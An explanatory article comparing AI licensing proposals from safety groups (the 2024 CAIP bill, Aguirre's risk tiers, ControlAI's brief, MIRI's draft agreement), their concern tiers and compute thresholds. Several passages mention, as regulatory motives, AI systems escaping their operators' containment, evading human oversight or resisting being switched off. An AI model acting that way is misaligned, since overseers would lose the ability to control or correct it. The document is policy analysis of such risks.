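# Concern tiers in AI licensing proposals from safety advocates

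## Training compute, licensing and the proposals discussed

In 2024 and 2025, several AI safety groups drafted laws and policy plans, none of them enacted, that would require a company to get official permission before training or releasing the most powerful AI models. Most of the drafts sort models into concern tiers, each with its own legal duties. A model's tier usually depends on the amount of computation used to train it, and sometimes on what it can do. Developers would have few or no duties in the lowest tier, and several drafts would ban models in the highest.

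### What training compute measures

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that a model has billions or trillions of weights and that nobody writes them by hand. Computers adjust them repeatedly to improve the model's score on some task, a process called training. A language model, for instance, scores better when it predicts the next piece of a text more accurately. No one can tell what a model can do from its weights, so developers find out largely by testing it.

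Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s, with the "s", means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or data centre works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

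Training compute totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros and 10^26 is ten times as much. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25, some sixty times more. In 2024, Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

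The proposals use both FLOP, which measures total computation, and FLOP/s, which measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, combines a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a separate licence for data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. A data centre running continuously at exactly that speed would take a little over three years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre uses limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. Hardware at that speed would reach the training limit in about 116 days.

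Legislators care about danger, and training compute is only a proxy for it. The case for using compute starts from scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers have measured between training compute and a model's error. As compute grows, along with data and model size, error falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. The law article gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that this kind of scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. That seems a good enough answer for a regulator worried about whether a model can do a particular harmful thing.

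Compute is also a practical legal test because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Leading models cost millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The advance estimate probably matters most for licensing. If developers need permission before training, someone must be able to apply the test before there is a model whose abilities can be examined.

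Training compute has known weaknesses as a stand-in for a model's abilities. Research cited in the article finds that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability roughly every nine months. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach might take half that nine months later, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would then miss it. Methods of counting compute also differ. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on a large and varied body of data, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The same model can therefore be above a threshold under one rule and below it under another.

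A different objection in Carnegie Endowment (2025) is that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so part of their capability and risk comes from outside any single model's training. It adds that rules based on training compute may quickly become outdated. The law article broadly favours compute thresholds (amounts of compute at which a legal duty begins) but accepts much of this criticism. It recommends using the thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way to update them.

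### Registration, licensing and prohibition

A law can attach controls of very different strength to the same threshold. Registration requires people to notify an authority, whose agreement is not needed, as when parents register a birth. Licensing is stronger because a person needs official permission before acting and the authority can refuse it, as happens when someone fails a driving test. Under a prohibition, such as the ban on drunk driving, there is no permission to apply for.

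Regulators often grade their controls by risk. According to the AI Now Institute, the US Food and Drug Administration's controls on medical software range from labelling and registration for the least risky products to approval before sale, with clinical studies, for the riskiest. Proponents also compare AI licensing to aviation regulation, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the litigation that AI licensing might provoke in the United States, lists the Federal Aviation Administration among the existing templates.

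Governments had already written compute thresholds into rules, but only at the lighter end of this range. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first one, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024. The duties in both were of the reporting and evaluation sort, and neither made a developer ask permission to train a model. The safety groups' drafts do, at least for the largest models. (The Center for AI Policy writes "permit" and ControlAI writes "licence"; the two words mean the same thing.)

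### The documents and their authors

Gladstone AI's Action Plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), was the first to appear. The US State Department commissioned it in November 2022, under a $250,000 contract, from what TIME described as a four-person company. The plan drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with over two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI laboratories. It is dated 26 February 2024 and became public on 11 March, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. It is a consultants' report with recommendations for the executive branch and Congress, and carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not the government's. Its five "lines of effort" run from interim safeguards to international law. The fourth would have Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license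 AI development and deployment.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a nonpartisan research and advocacy group in Washington. Its *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the 2024 CAIP bill) on 9 April. The bill is model legislation, a text that an outside group drafts in statutory form and offers to members of Congress, who may introduce it, borrow from it or ignore it. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March, links the bill to Gladstone's fourth line of effort, though the group adds that it does not agree with every suggestion in the 284-page plan. The bill's proposed agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, has nearly the same name as Gladstone's. Only this bill uses the labels that run from "low-concern" to "extremely high-concern". The Center for AI Policy (2025)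 later published a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

ControlAI staff wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024). In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), ControlAI describes itself as a non-profit, non-partisan organisation that works on global security risks from advanced AI. *A Narrow Path* is a long policy plan for governments in general, without the section numbers and penalties of a bill, and it has three phases. The first would set up national laws and institutions to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The second would build international institutions to stop that arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states. The third covers the science of AI that people can keep under control.

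ControlAI then condensed the national part into a licensing brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, that a legislator could read in a few minutes. The brief is part of a campaign that ControlAI dates from March 2025. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reduces the campaign to two steps: design the policies, then persuade everyone who matters in the democratic process. ControlAI's *How to Help* page invites citizens to send the brief to their representatives.

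The brief exists in several national versions, which share three licences (for training, for large data centres and for applications) and a list of prohibited capabilities. They differ mainly in the choice of regulator. For Britain, ControlAI proposes to turn the AI Security Institute, an advisory body, into a regulator with statutory powers under the science ministry. In the American version, which has more about national security, ControlAI asks Congress for an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by a panel of commissioners split roughly evenly between the parties.

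*Keep the Future Human*, dated 5 March 2025, is an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the head of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He writes for the general public as well as governments, and most of the essay argues against building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He proposes four measures: an accounting system for compute, hard caps on compute, strict liability (legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault) for the most dangerous systems, and regulation by risk level, using five tiers of his own. The appendixes are detailed enough to compare with a bill, but Aguirre presents their steps as an example of how his limits could work.

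A single country could start on any of these plans, but safety advocates have also proposed international agreements. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would cap the compute in any training run worldwide. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of training with FLOP thresholds, check compliance by tracking AI chips, and restrict some kinds of research. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities and that the United States would lose its technological lead.

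### Why permission in advance

Two concerns appear in all of these documents. One is loss of control, in which an AI system becomes capable enough to escape human efforts to contain it. The other is misuse that could cause mass casualties, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Harris and colleagues pair them as "loss of control" and "weaponization". The concerns extend beyond campaigners, and the 2023 executive order listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human oversight among its reasons for monitoring large models.

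The proposals emphasise different dangers. ControlAI writes mostly about superintelligence and extinction. Aguirre lists the most dangers, including the concentration of power in a few companies, the mass automation of intellectual work and war between states that fear each other's AI. He also holds that many of these would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. A licence that only checks whether a system is safe and obedient would not address those remaining dangers, which is a reason to limit what anyone may build.

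The case for licensing AI companies in advance, instead of punishing them only after something goes wrong, starts with the size of the possible harm. Most industries are regulated largely by punishment after the fact. But courts can award damages only after an injury, and victims can collect only if they survive and the defendant can pay. Harris and colleagues call for a wide margin of safety because of the severity, uncertainty and irreversibility of the risks. For example, they warn that someone could steal an American developer's most advanced model and use it against the United States. Fining the developer would not get the copy back.

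Harris and colleagues describe laboratory executives who acknowledge the dangers in public but keep accelerating because their competitors do. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, made the same point in the April release, saying that "private AI companies lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". The threat of a lawsuit could change those incentives somewhat, and both the 2024 CAIP bill and the Gladstone plan include civil and criminal liability alongside their permits and licences. But the threat works best on people who expect to be around for the lawsuit and to lose more from it than they would gain by winning the race.

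The remaining consideration is timing, since governments write rules slowly and the advocates expected AI to move fast. *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, by Green-Lowe, urged Congress to have a framework in place before AI systems become too powerful to control. The technical facts about training support this. If dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, a rule that waits for evidence of danger in a finished model may start too late. The argument is weak because it does not depend on how likely the danger is, so it would justify requiring advance permission for a great many technologies. A reader who thinks loss of control is far-fetched will find the burden too great.

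Opponents objected to the requirement for advance permission itself. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 CAIP bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", the American legal term for a rule that stops speech before it happens. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, dismissed this in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, as the sort of thing Cato always says, though he worried about how much discretion the permit system would give officials. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats the First Amendment and administrative law as serious grounds for challenge. It finds little obstacle in equal protection or substantive due process, but concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because from then on officials could not take that interest away without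 fair procedure.

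## The tiers defined and compared

Every concern tier has a trigger that determines which models belong to it, a duty their developers must meet, and a consequence for developers who fail to meet it. Similarly, road law requires a special licence to drive a lorry above a certain weight, and anyone who drives without that licence can expect a fine.

### The four levels of the 2024 CAIP bill

Mowshowitz quotes the bill's definitions. A low-concern system (Tier 1) has no capabilities "likely to pose major security risks". A medium-concern system (Tier 2) has "a small chance of acquiring at least one capability" that could pose such risks. The bill gives the example of a system that turns out somewhat more powerful, or somewhat less well controlled, than expected, and so might substantially speed up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous artificial agents.

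Those words are hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the bill adds a starting rule based on FLOP. A system counts as low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. At 10^24 or more, it counts as medium-concern unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. GPT-3 would be below the threshold, and GPT-4 would be at roughly twenty times the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low.

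A system is high-concern (Tier 3) if it has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The definition contains no FLOP figure. According to the bill, the second criterion is there because nobody fully understands the threats from such systems yet. Whether a system meets it depends on what other developers have built. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023, but a new model with the same abilities would no longer be, so it would be medium-concern unless one of those abilities could itself pose major security risks.

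Low-concern developers presumably have no duties. Medium-concern developers must register a training plan before they start, stating the system's purpose, the maximum compute they will use and the location of the computers. They must then test the system every month, and stop training and report to the agency if it scores 80 per cent on any of the benchmarks that mark high concern. High-concern developers need separate permits for their hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights and for deployment. Anyone who trains a model after the agency has refused a permit commits a felony punishable by ten to twenty-five years in prison.

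The bill leaves the top level, "extremely high-concern", for the agency to define within twelve months of passage. The agency would have thirty months to write the rules for deploying such systems, so the definition could take effect up to a year and a half before the rules. Mowshowitz complained that the drafters should have offered at least a provisional definition, though he expected the level to work as a ban. Because the agency must consider how dangerous a model's weights are when it decides on a permit to hold them, he thought the bill implied several categories within high-concern, and he wanted it to spell them out.

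### Five tiers in *Keep the Future Human*

In an appendix to his essay, Aguirre sets out five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. The first four depend on how many of three properties a system has to a strong degree:

- Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots are strong in it, and GPT-4 is not.
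- Generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks that the developer never trained the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 is strong in it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is not.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 model qualify, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

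Aguirre places a system in RT-0, RT-1, RT-2 or RT-3 according to whether it is strong in none, one, two or all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. His examples put GPT-4 in RT-1 for its generality, alongside AlphaFold, a very different program. RT-4 depends on compute alone and covers any model above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use.

RT-0 has no requirements. In RT-1, developers may train freely, but national authorities may ask for a safety case before people use the system, depending on its risk and use. (A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.) RT-2 adds registration of training, a compulsory safety case and independent audits. In RT-3, a government must approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts, and the safety case must also cover specific features, such as a kill switch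 that nobody can remove. RT-4 systems are prohibited until governments agree to lift the compute cap. The tier table has no penalties. The consequences come from the liability rules that Aguirre proposes in a separate appendix.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) published the same five tiers a month earlier, with different duties. Its version makes safety audits compulsory in RT-1 and requires formal verification in RT-3, meaning a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre replaced the proof with a safety case and added "alignment with human values" to the list of features. He calls his essay compatible with the institute's position but not a statement of it, so "the RT-3 requirement" can refer to either version.

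A change in the definition of autonomy may matter more. The Future of Life Institute's February text covers a system that "is able to perform" many-step tasks, and in March Aguirre added systems that "can easily be made to perform" them. The institute had placed o3 in Tier 2, but programmers can often turn a general model into an agent by connecting it to other software. Under the March wording, many expert-level models would probably count as strong in all three properties, and their developers would then need approval before training.

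### Licences and prohibitions in ControlAI's brief

ControlAI describes its licensing system as "three-tiered", but the tiers are three licences, not levels of concern. Each licence covers a different activity, so a company that trained a model, ran a large data centre and built applications on the model would need all three. The brief has no higher class for a training run ten or a hundred times above its threshold.

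The prohibitions are separate from the licences and apply to models of any size. They cover AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, systems without a safety case, systems that can escape the environment their operators set for them, and AI that improves other AI. If a developer breaks a prohibition, the regulator could withdraw the developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue a criminal case.

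| Draft | Level or rule | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 CAIP bill | Low-concern | No capability likely to pose major security risks; initially under 10^24 FLOP | None |
| | Medium-concern | Small chance of such a capability; initially 10^24 FLOP or more | Register the training plan and test monthly |
| | High-concern | At least one such capability, or at or very near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
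| | Extremely high-concern | Agency to define | Agency to write |
| Aguirre | RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None |
| | RT-1 | Strong in one | None for training; possible safety case before use |
| | RT-2 | Strong in two | Register training; safety case and independent audits before use |
| | RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval before training; stricter safety case before use |
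| | RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |
| ControlAI | Training licence | Training run above 10^25 FLOP | Risk plan, including shutdown procedures |
| | Compute licence | Data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track hardware and verify customers' identities |
| | Application licence | Application that uses a licensed model | Licence, automatic if capabilities do not rise significantly |
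| | Prohibitions | A listed capability, at any size | Do not build or deploy |

The drafts disagree most about models in the middle. A new model that matched GPT-4 in 2023 and used as much compute would have needed four permits under the 2024 CAIP bill and a training licence under ControlAI's brief. Under Aguirre's RT-1, it would have needed nothing before training, although he proposes in another appendix that the United States register every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

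### Use categories and companies' own levels

Many AI laws sort by use instead. The EU's AI Act has a "high-risk" category for uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A small program that ranks CVs is high-risk under the Act, but if it was trained with 10^20 FLOP it would be low-concern under the 2024 CAIP bill. A frontier model used only to write birthday poems would be high-concern under the bill but not high-risk under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) similarly separates American state bills on uses, like healthcare and employment, from those on types of technology, like frontier models and chatbots. The AI Act combines both approaches, since it also has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can add smaller models to that class.

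The safety groups mostly base their tiers on the model because their worries don't depend on the purpose a seller declares. A thief who copies a model's weights can put them to any use. Purpose still plays a small role in some drafts. Aguirre lets authorities consider use in RT-1, and the 2024 CAIP bill has a fast-track application form for a list of purposes that includes fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz was uneasy about that list and argued that fast-track treatment should depend mainly on what a system can do.

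AI companies also have their own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, to which the Future of Life Institute likened its tiers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that a dozen share elements such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. These amount to a trigger and a duty, but a company's own policy carries no legal penalty, and the company can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute expects competition to push companies into abandoning such promises.

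Some American states have begun to close this gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on frontier AI rules that centre on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and cites California's S.B. 53 as one example. Under such a law the state can punish a developer, but the developer still sets the thresholds for its own levels.

### A large weather model and a small biology model

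Suppose a national weather service trained a forecasting model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The model forecasts better than any meteorologist and can do nothing else. It would be at least medium-concern under the 2024 CAIP bill's starting rule, because the rule doesn't depend on a model's purpose. The weather service would have to register the training run and test the model every month for abilities it almost certainly lacks.

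Neil Chilson wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the bill's agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied in July 2024 that the bill "explicitly exempts" weather models. Mowshowitz found weather forecasting on the fast-track list, which allows an application of less than two pages. On that account both men overstated their case, since developers would still have to apply, but the application would be short. There is some reason to keep the application. In comments Mowshowitz published, Jules Robins, who also read the bill, warned that training on a narrow task could produce broad abilities. For example, a model for predicting supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast the whole Earth system.

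Under ControlAI's brief the weather service would need a training licence, because the requirement depends only on compute, although the brief's introduction mentions "general intelligence benchmarks", which might exempt a forecasting model. Aguirre's tiers handle the case better. The forecasting model is strong only in intelligence, so it is in RT-1, and a sensible authority would ask for little or nothing before its release. If it were trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, it would be in RT-4 and illegal, however harmless it was. Aguirre probably doesn't see this as much of a problem, because he notes that AI for scientific prediction uses far less compute than his cap.

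Suppose a laboratory trained a model on genetic data with only 10^23 FLOP, and the model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. ControlAI's training licence would not apply, but the prohibitions it proposes might, since they forbid systems without a "robust" argument that the AI won't use "the capabilities of concern". Biology would have to be one of those capabilities, and the brief's list of prohibitions does not mention it. The wording also concerns what the AI itself might do, whereas the danger here is a person using it as a tool.

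Aguirre's count puts the biology model in RT-1 with the weather model because it measures how capable a system is, not how much harm is possible in the system's field. The authorities then have discretion over whether to demand a safety case for the biology model. The Future of Life Institute's earlier version is safer in this case because it makes RT-1 audits compulsory.

The 2024 CAIP bill would put the biology model in two tiers. The model is low-concern under the FLOP rule, but it also meets the definition of high-concern because it has a capability that could pose major security risks. The medium-concern clause excludes models that qualify for a higher tier, but the low-concern clause, as Mowshowitz quotes it, has no such exception. The agency could fix this with one sentence. The harder problem is that monthly tests begin at medium-concern, so nobody would have a duty to find out what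 the model could do.

Company policies set their biology thresholds by capability, which avoids the problem of size. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most of them depend on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. A specialised model that mainly helped trained biologists might not meet that test. The policies METR compared come from large companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so a university laboratory would have no such policy to follow unless it wrote one.

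## Compute thresholds and why the numbers differ

Three of the proposals set a threshold at 10^24 FLOP, with different consequences. Under the 2024 CAIP bill, a developer who reaches it must register a training plan and test the model every month. Under MIRI's draft agreement, nobody may train a new model above it. Under the treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023, governments would ban the development, possession and use of systems above it. That ban would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale at the time and had been trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

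A compute threshold means little unless the reader knows what duty it triggers. Someone who sees only a tiny chance that a model of a given size is dangerous might still support making its developer fill in a form, but would probably object to a ban.

### The totals and the reasons for them

Mowshowitz complained that 10^24 was too low for the bill's medium-concern tier, and that he kept finding the figure in drafts of this kind. He agreed with much of the bill, including the monitoring of large training runs, but objected to what he called the price. He expected safety rules to impose real costs eventually, but thought that imposing those costs too early could backfire. He took a similar line in *On the Gladstone Report*, his review of the Gladstone plan. Harris and colleagues held that catastrophic risks come from a few places and that most AI work should proceed freely. Mowshowitz agreed,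 and saw this as a reason for higher thresholds.

Training costs support him. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* put the price of a 10^26 FLOP run at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A run a hundredth of that size would cost a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars, which many ordinary companies can afford.

Evidence from the following year weakens the complaint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI paper that presents the draft agreement, cites training compute estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describes both as near the frontier. Being near the frontier doesn't make either model dangerous, but a regulator who had raised the threshold to 10^25 would have had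 no reason to look at them.

ControlAI's training licence would not have covered either model, because it starts at 10^25 FLOP. Its brief doesn't explain the figure, which is also the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Using the same figure at least means European developers don't have to track two thresholds.

American legislators have mostly preferred 10^26, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Biden's executive order used it, and so do California's S.B. 53 and a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. When California's legislature debated an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, Asterisk noted that 10^26 would exclude every model then released, including GPT-4. Most of the safety groups wanted rules that would cover existing models too.

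Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is the highest number in any of the drafts, but runs above it would be banned. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* contain no derivation of the number, and Aguirre introduces it as an example. It makes more sense alongside his lower thresholds. He would require registration at 10^25 and shield developers from strict liability below a level at least ten times lower than the cap. A government would therefore know about a large run long before it came near 10^27.

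The cap is about fifty times GPT-4's estimated training compute, but a large company could reach it. In 2024 a reader of *On the Gladstone Report* estimated that with half of 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then among the fastest for AI, Meta could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in about a year.

The MIRI researchers explain their figures more fully than anyone else. They argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic, so they recommend a cautious figure. They also expect better algorithms to make a 10^24 FLOP model considerably more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. For training runs from 10^22 up to 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used only approved training methods.

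This argument from caution would justify 10^23, or an even lower threshold, just as well. Scher and colleagues seem to have settled on 10^24 because they want to keep the benefits of current AI. They would let people keep running existing models, including ones far above the threshold, and would stop only new training.

Miotti and Wasil were stricter, proposing a ban on possession and use at 10^24. Above a lower threshold of 10^21, developers would need safeguards such as risk assessments and audits. GPT-3 used about three hundred times that much training compute. ControlAI, which Miotti founded, now asks national governments for a licence at 10^25 instead of a ban at 10^24. A licence was probably easier to propose, and ControlAI still calls for a separate prohibition on superintelligence.

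Gladstone's team, replying to Mowshowitz's review, said that every numerical threshold in its plan was only an example, included to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set. According to TIME, one example was a tier starting just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The team said that AI changes too quickly for any number to stay right for long. Mowshowitz admitted he had missed that the numbers were examples, but answered that people would treat them as a proposal anyway, so an author should pick examples they would defend.

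### From totals to data centres

Several drafts also limit hardware speed, in FLOP/s. Dividing total compute by speed gives the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, which is about 3.2 years for ControlAI's two thresholds and 116 days for Aguirre's cap. Aguirre also wants extra checks on any tightly connected cluster that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s, which could complete a run at his registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same 116 days.

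These speeds are easier to picture as numbers of chips. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit calculations.

| Speed | Where it appears | H100 chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | MIRI's limit outside monitored sites | 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | ControlAI's compute licence | 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
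| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre's extra hardware checks | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre's cap on running an AI | 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

Real training takes longer, because no data centre keeps its chips at full speed. The reader who calculated Meta's capacity assumed the chips would be busy two-thirds of the time, and the MIRI researchers assume half the time in their cost estimates.

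ControlAI's data-centre threshold looks low in terms of hardware cost. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a hundred would cost around $3 million. A university with a hundred H100s would need a compute licence, though it would take at least three years to finish a run large enough to require a training licence. The executive order set its own data-centre threshold a thousand times higher, at 10^20 operations per second (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

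One reason for a low figure is that developers might spread a training run over many small sites. Jules Robins raised this possibility in comments on the 2024 CAIP bill, comparing it to how SETI once used idle home computers to search for alien signals. Mowshowitz replied that such training would be very inefficient for some time and hard to scale up to dangerous models. If Mowshowitz is right, ControlAI could raise its threshold to 10^18 without losing much, because a centre below that speed would still need at least 116 days for a licensed run.

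MIRI's hardware limit fits its training thresholds better. Someone with sixteen H100s outside a monitored site could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so small violations of the approval rule would be easy, but a run at the banned level would take at least two years.

The executive order and Aguirre's proposal both set a threshold of 10^20, but they apply it to different things. The order applied it to the capacity of a whole data centre, and owners of data centres above it only had to report them. Aguirre's proposal applies it to the speed at which an AI runs, and exceeding it would be illegal.

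### What counts towards the total

The 2024 CAIP bill's initial rule refers to the compute a system used "during its final training run". This most naturally means the long run that produces the model, excluding earlier failed experiments. But developers usually fine-tune a model afterwards, so a lawyer could argue that a short fine-tuning run was the final one, and that a model built with 10^26 FLOP was therefore low-concern.

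Aguirre proposes a much broader count, based on a "compute causal graph". To build the graph, an auditor works backwards from the finished model and counts every computation whose result could have changed it, including data preparation, the main training run and any fine-tuning. If another AI produced some of the data, the auditor adds the computation behind that AI, and so on. The chain stops where a person made a significant change to the material.

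Suppose a company takes a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. Under Aguirre's method, the new model counts as 2.01 × 10^25 FLOP, plus any compute the company used to prepare the data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model often picks up much of the larger one's ability. Aguirre adds the two models' totals together in this case too.

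Abandoned training runs don't count toward the total if people choose which run to keep. A laboratory could therefore train twenty models at 10^26 FLOP each, have its staff pick the best, and report 10^26. If software made the choice, all twenty runs would apparently count, because a different result in any of them might have changed the winner. The total would then be 2 × 10^27, double Aguirre's cap. An inspector would have difficulty telling these two laboratories apart, and a company could easily ask someone to approve the software's choice.

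Tracing data is similarly difficult. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and nobody can reliably tell how much a person changed it. Strictly applied, the method could count the compute of several large models toward almost any new one.

California's approach is between the two. S.B. 53 counts the original training run plus later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Unlike Aguirre's method, it doesn't mention the compute behind a larger model that supplied the data. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million.

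Thresholds also depend on what counts as an operation. Miotti and Wasil defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Read literally, their treaty would count almost none of the operations in such a run. The executive order avoided part of the problem by counting both integer and floating-point operations, although it counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

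### Four models under each draft

Four example models illustrate the differences. The first is a university's language model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which a small cluster could do in a week or two. The second is at GPT-4's scale, 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The third is at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly where outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, which was among the largest models with such an estimate when it came out in 2025. The fourth is a small model that a company trains with 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of the second model. The table applies only the compute rules and ignores what each model can do.

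| Draft or law | University model | GPT-4's scale | Grok 4's scale | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 CAIP bill | No duty | Register, test monthly | Register, test monthly | No duty |
| ControlAI brief | No duty | Training licence | Training licence | No duty on its own run |
| Aguirre | No duty | Register | Register; half the cap | Register, if the larger model counts |
| 2023 treaty | Safeguards | Banned | Banned | Safeguards; banned if the larger model counts |
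| MIRI agreement | On the approval threshold | New training banned | New training banned | Approval and monitoring |
| California's S.B. 53 | No duty | No duty | Frontier developer's duties | No duty |

The second column has the widest spread. A company that wanted to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 today would have no duty in California. It would have to fill in a form under Aguirre's rules and get a licence from ControlAI's regulator, and MIRI's agreement would prohibit the training. Some of these differences reflect disagreement about how dangerous GPT-4 was. But MIRI's threshold is low because its researchers want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and a ban that started above today's best models would allow more of it.

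Only the international agreements would cover the university model. The treaty would require safeguards starting at a tenth of the compute the model's developers used, and MIRI's rules would require approval for a run slightly larger than theirs. These requirements would be a heavy demand on an academic department, and they are one reason the two documents would be difficult to enforce without extensive monitoring.

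The FLOP rule in the 2024 CAIP bill puts a Grok 4-scale model in the same tier as a model 500 times smaller. Only the bill's other criteria, which cover dangerous capabilities and closeness to the frontier, would move the larger model up to high-concern.

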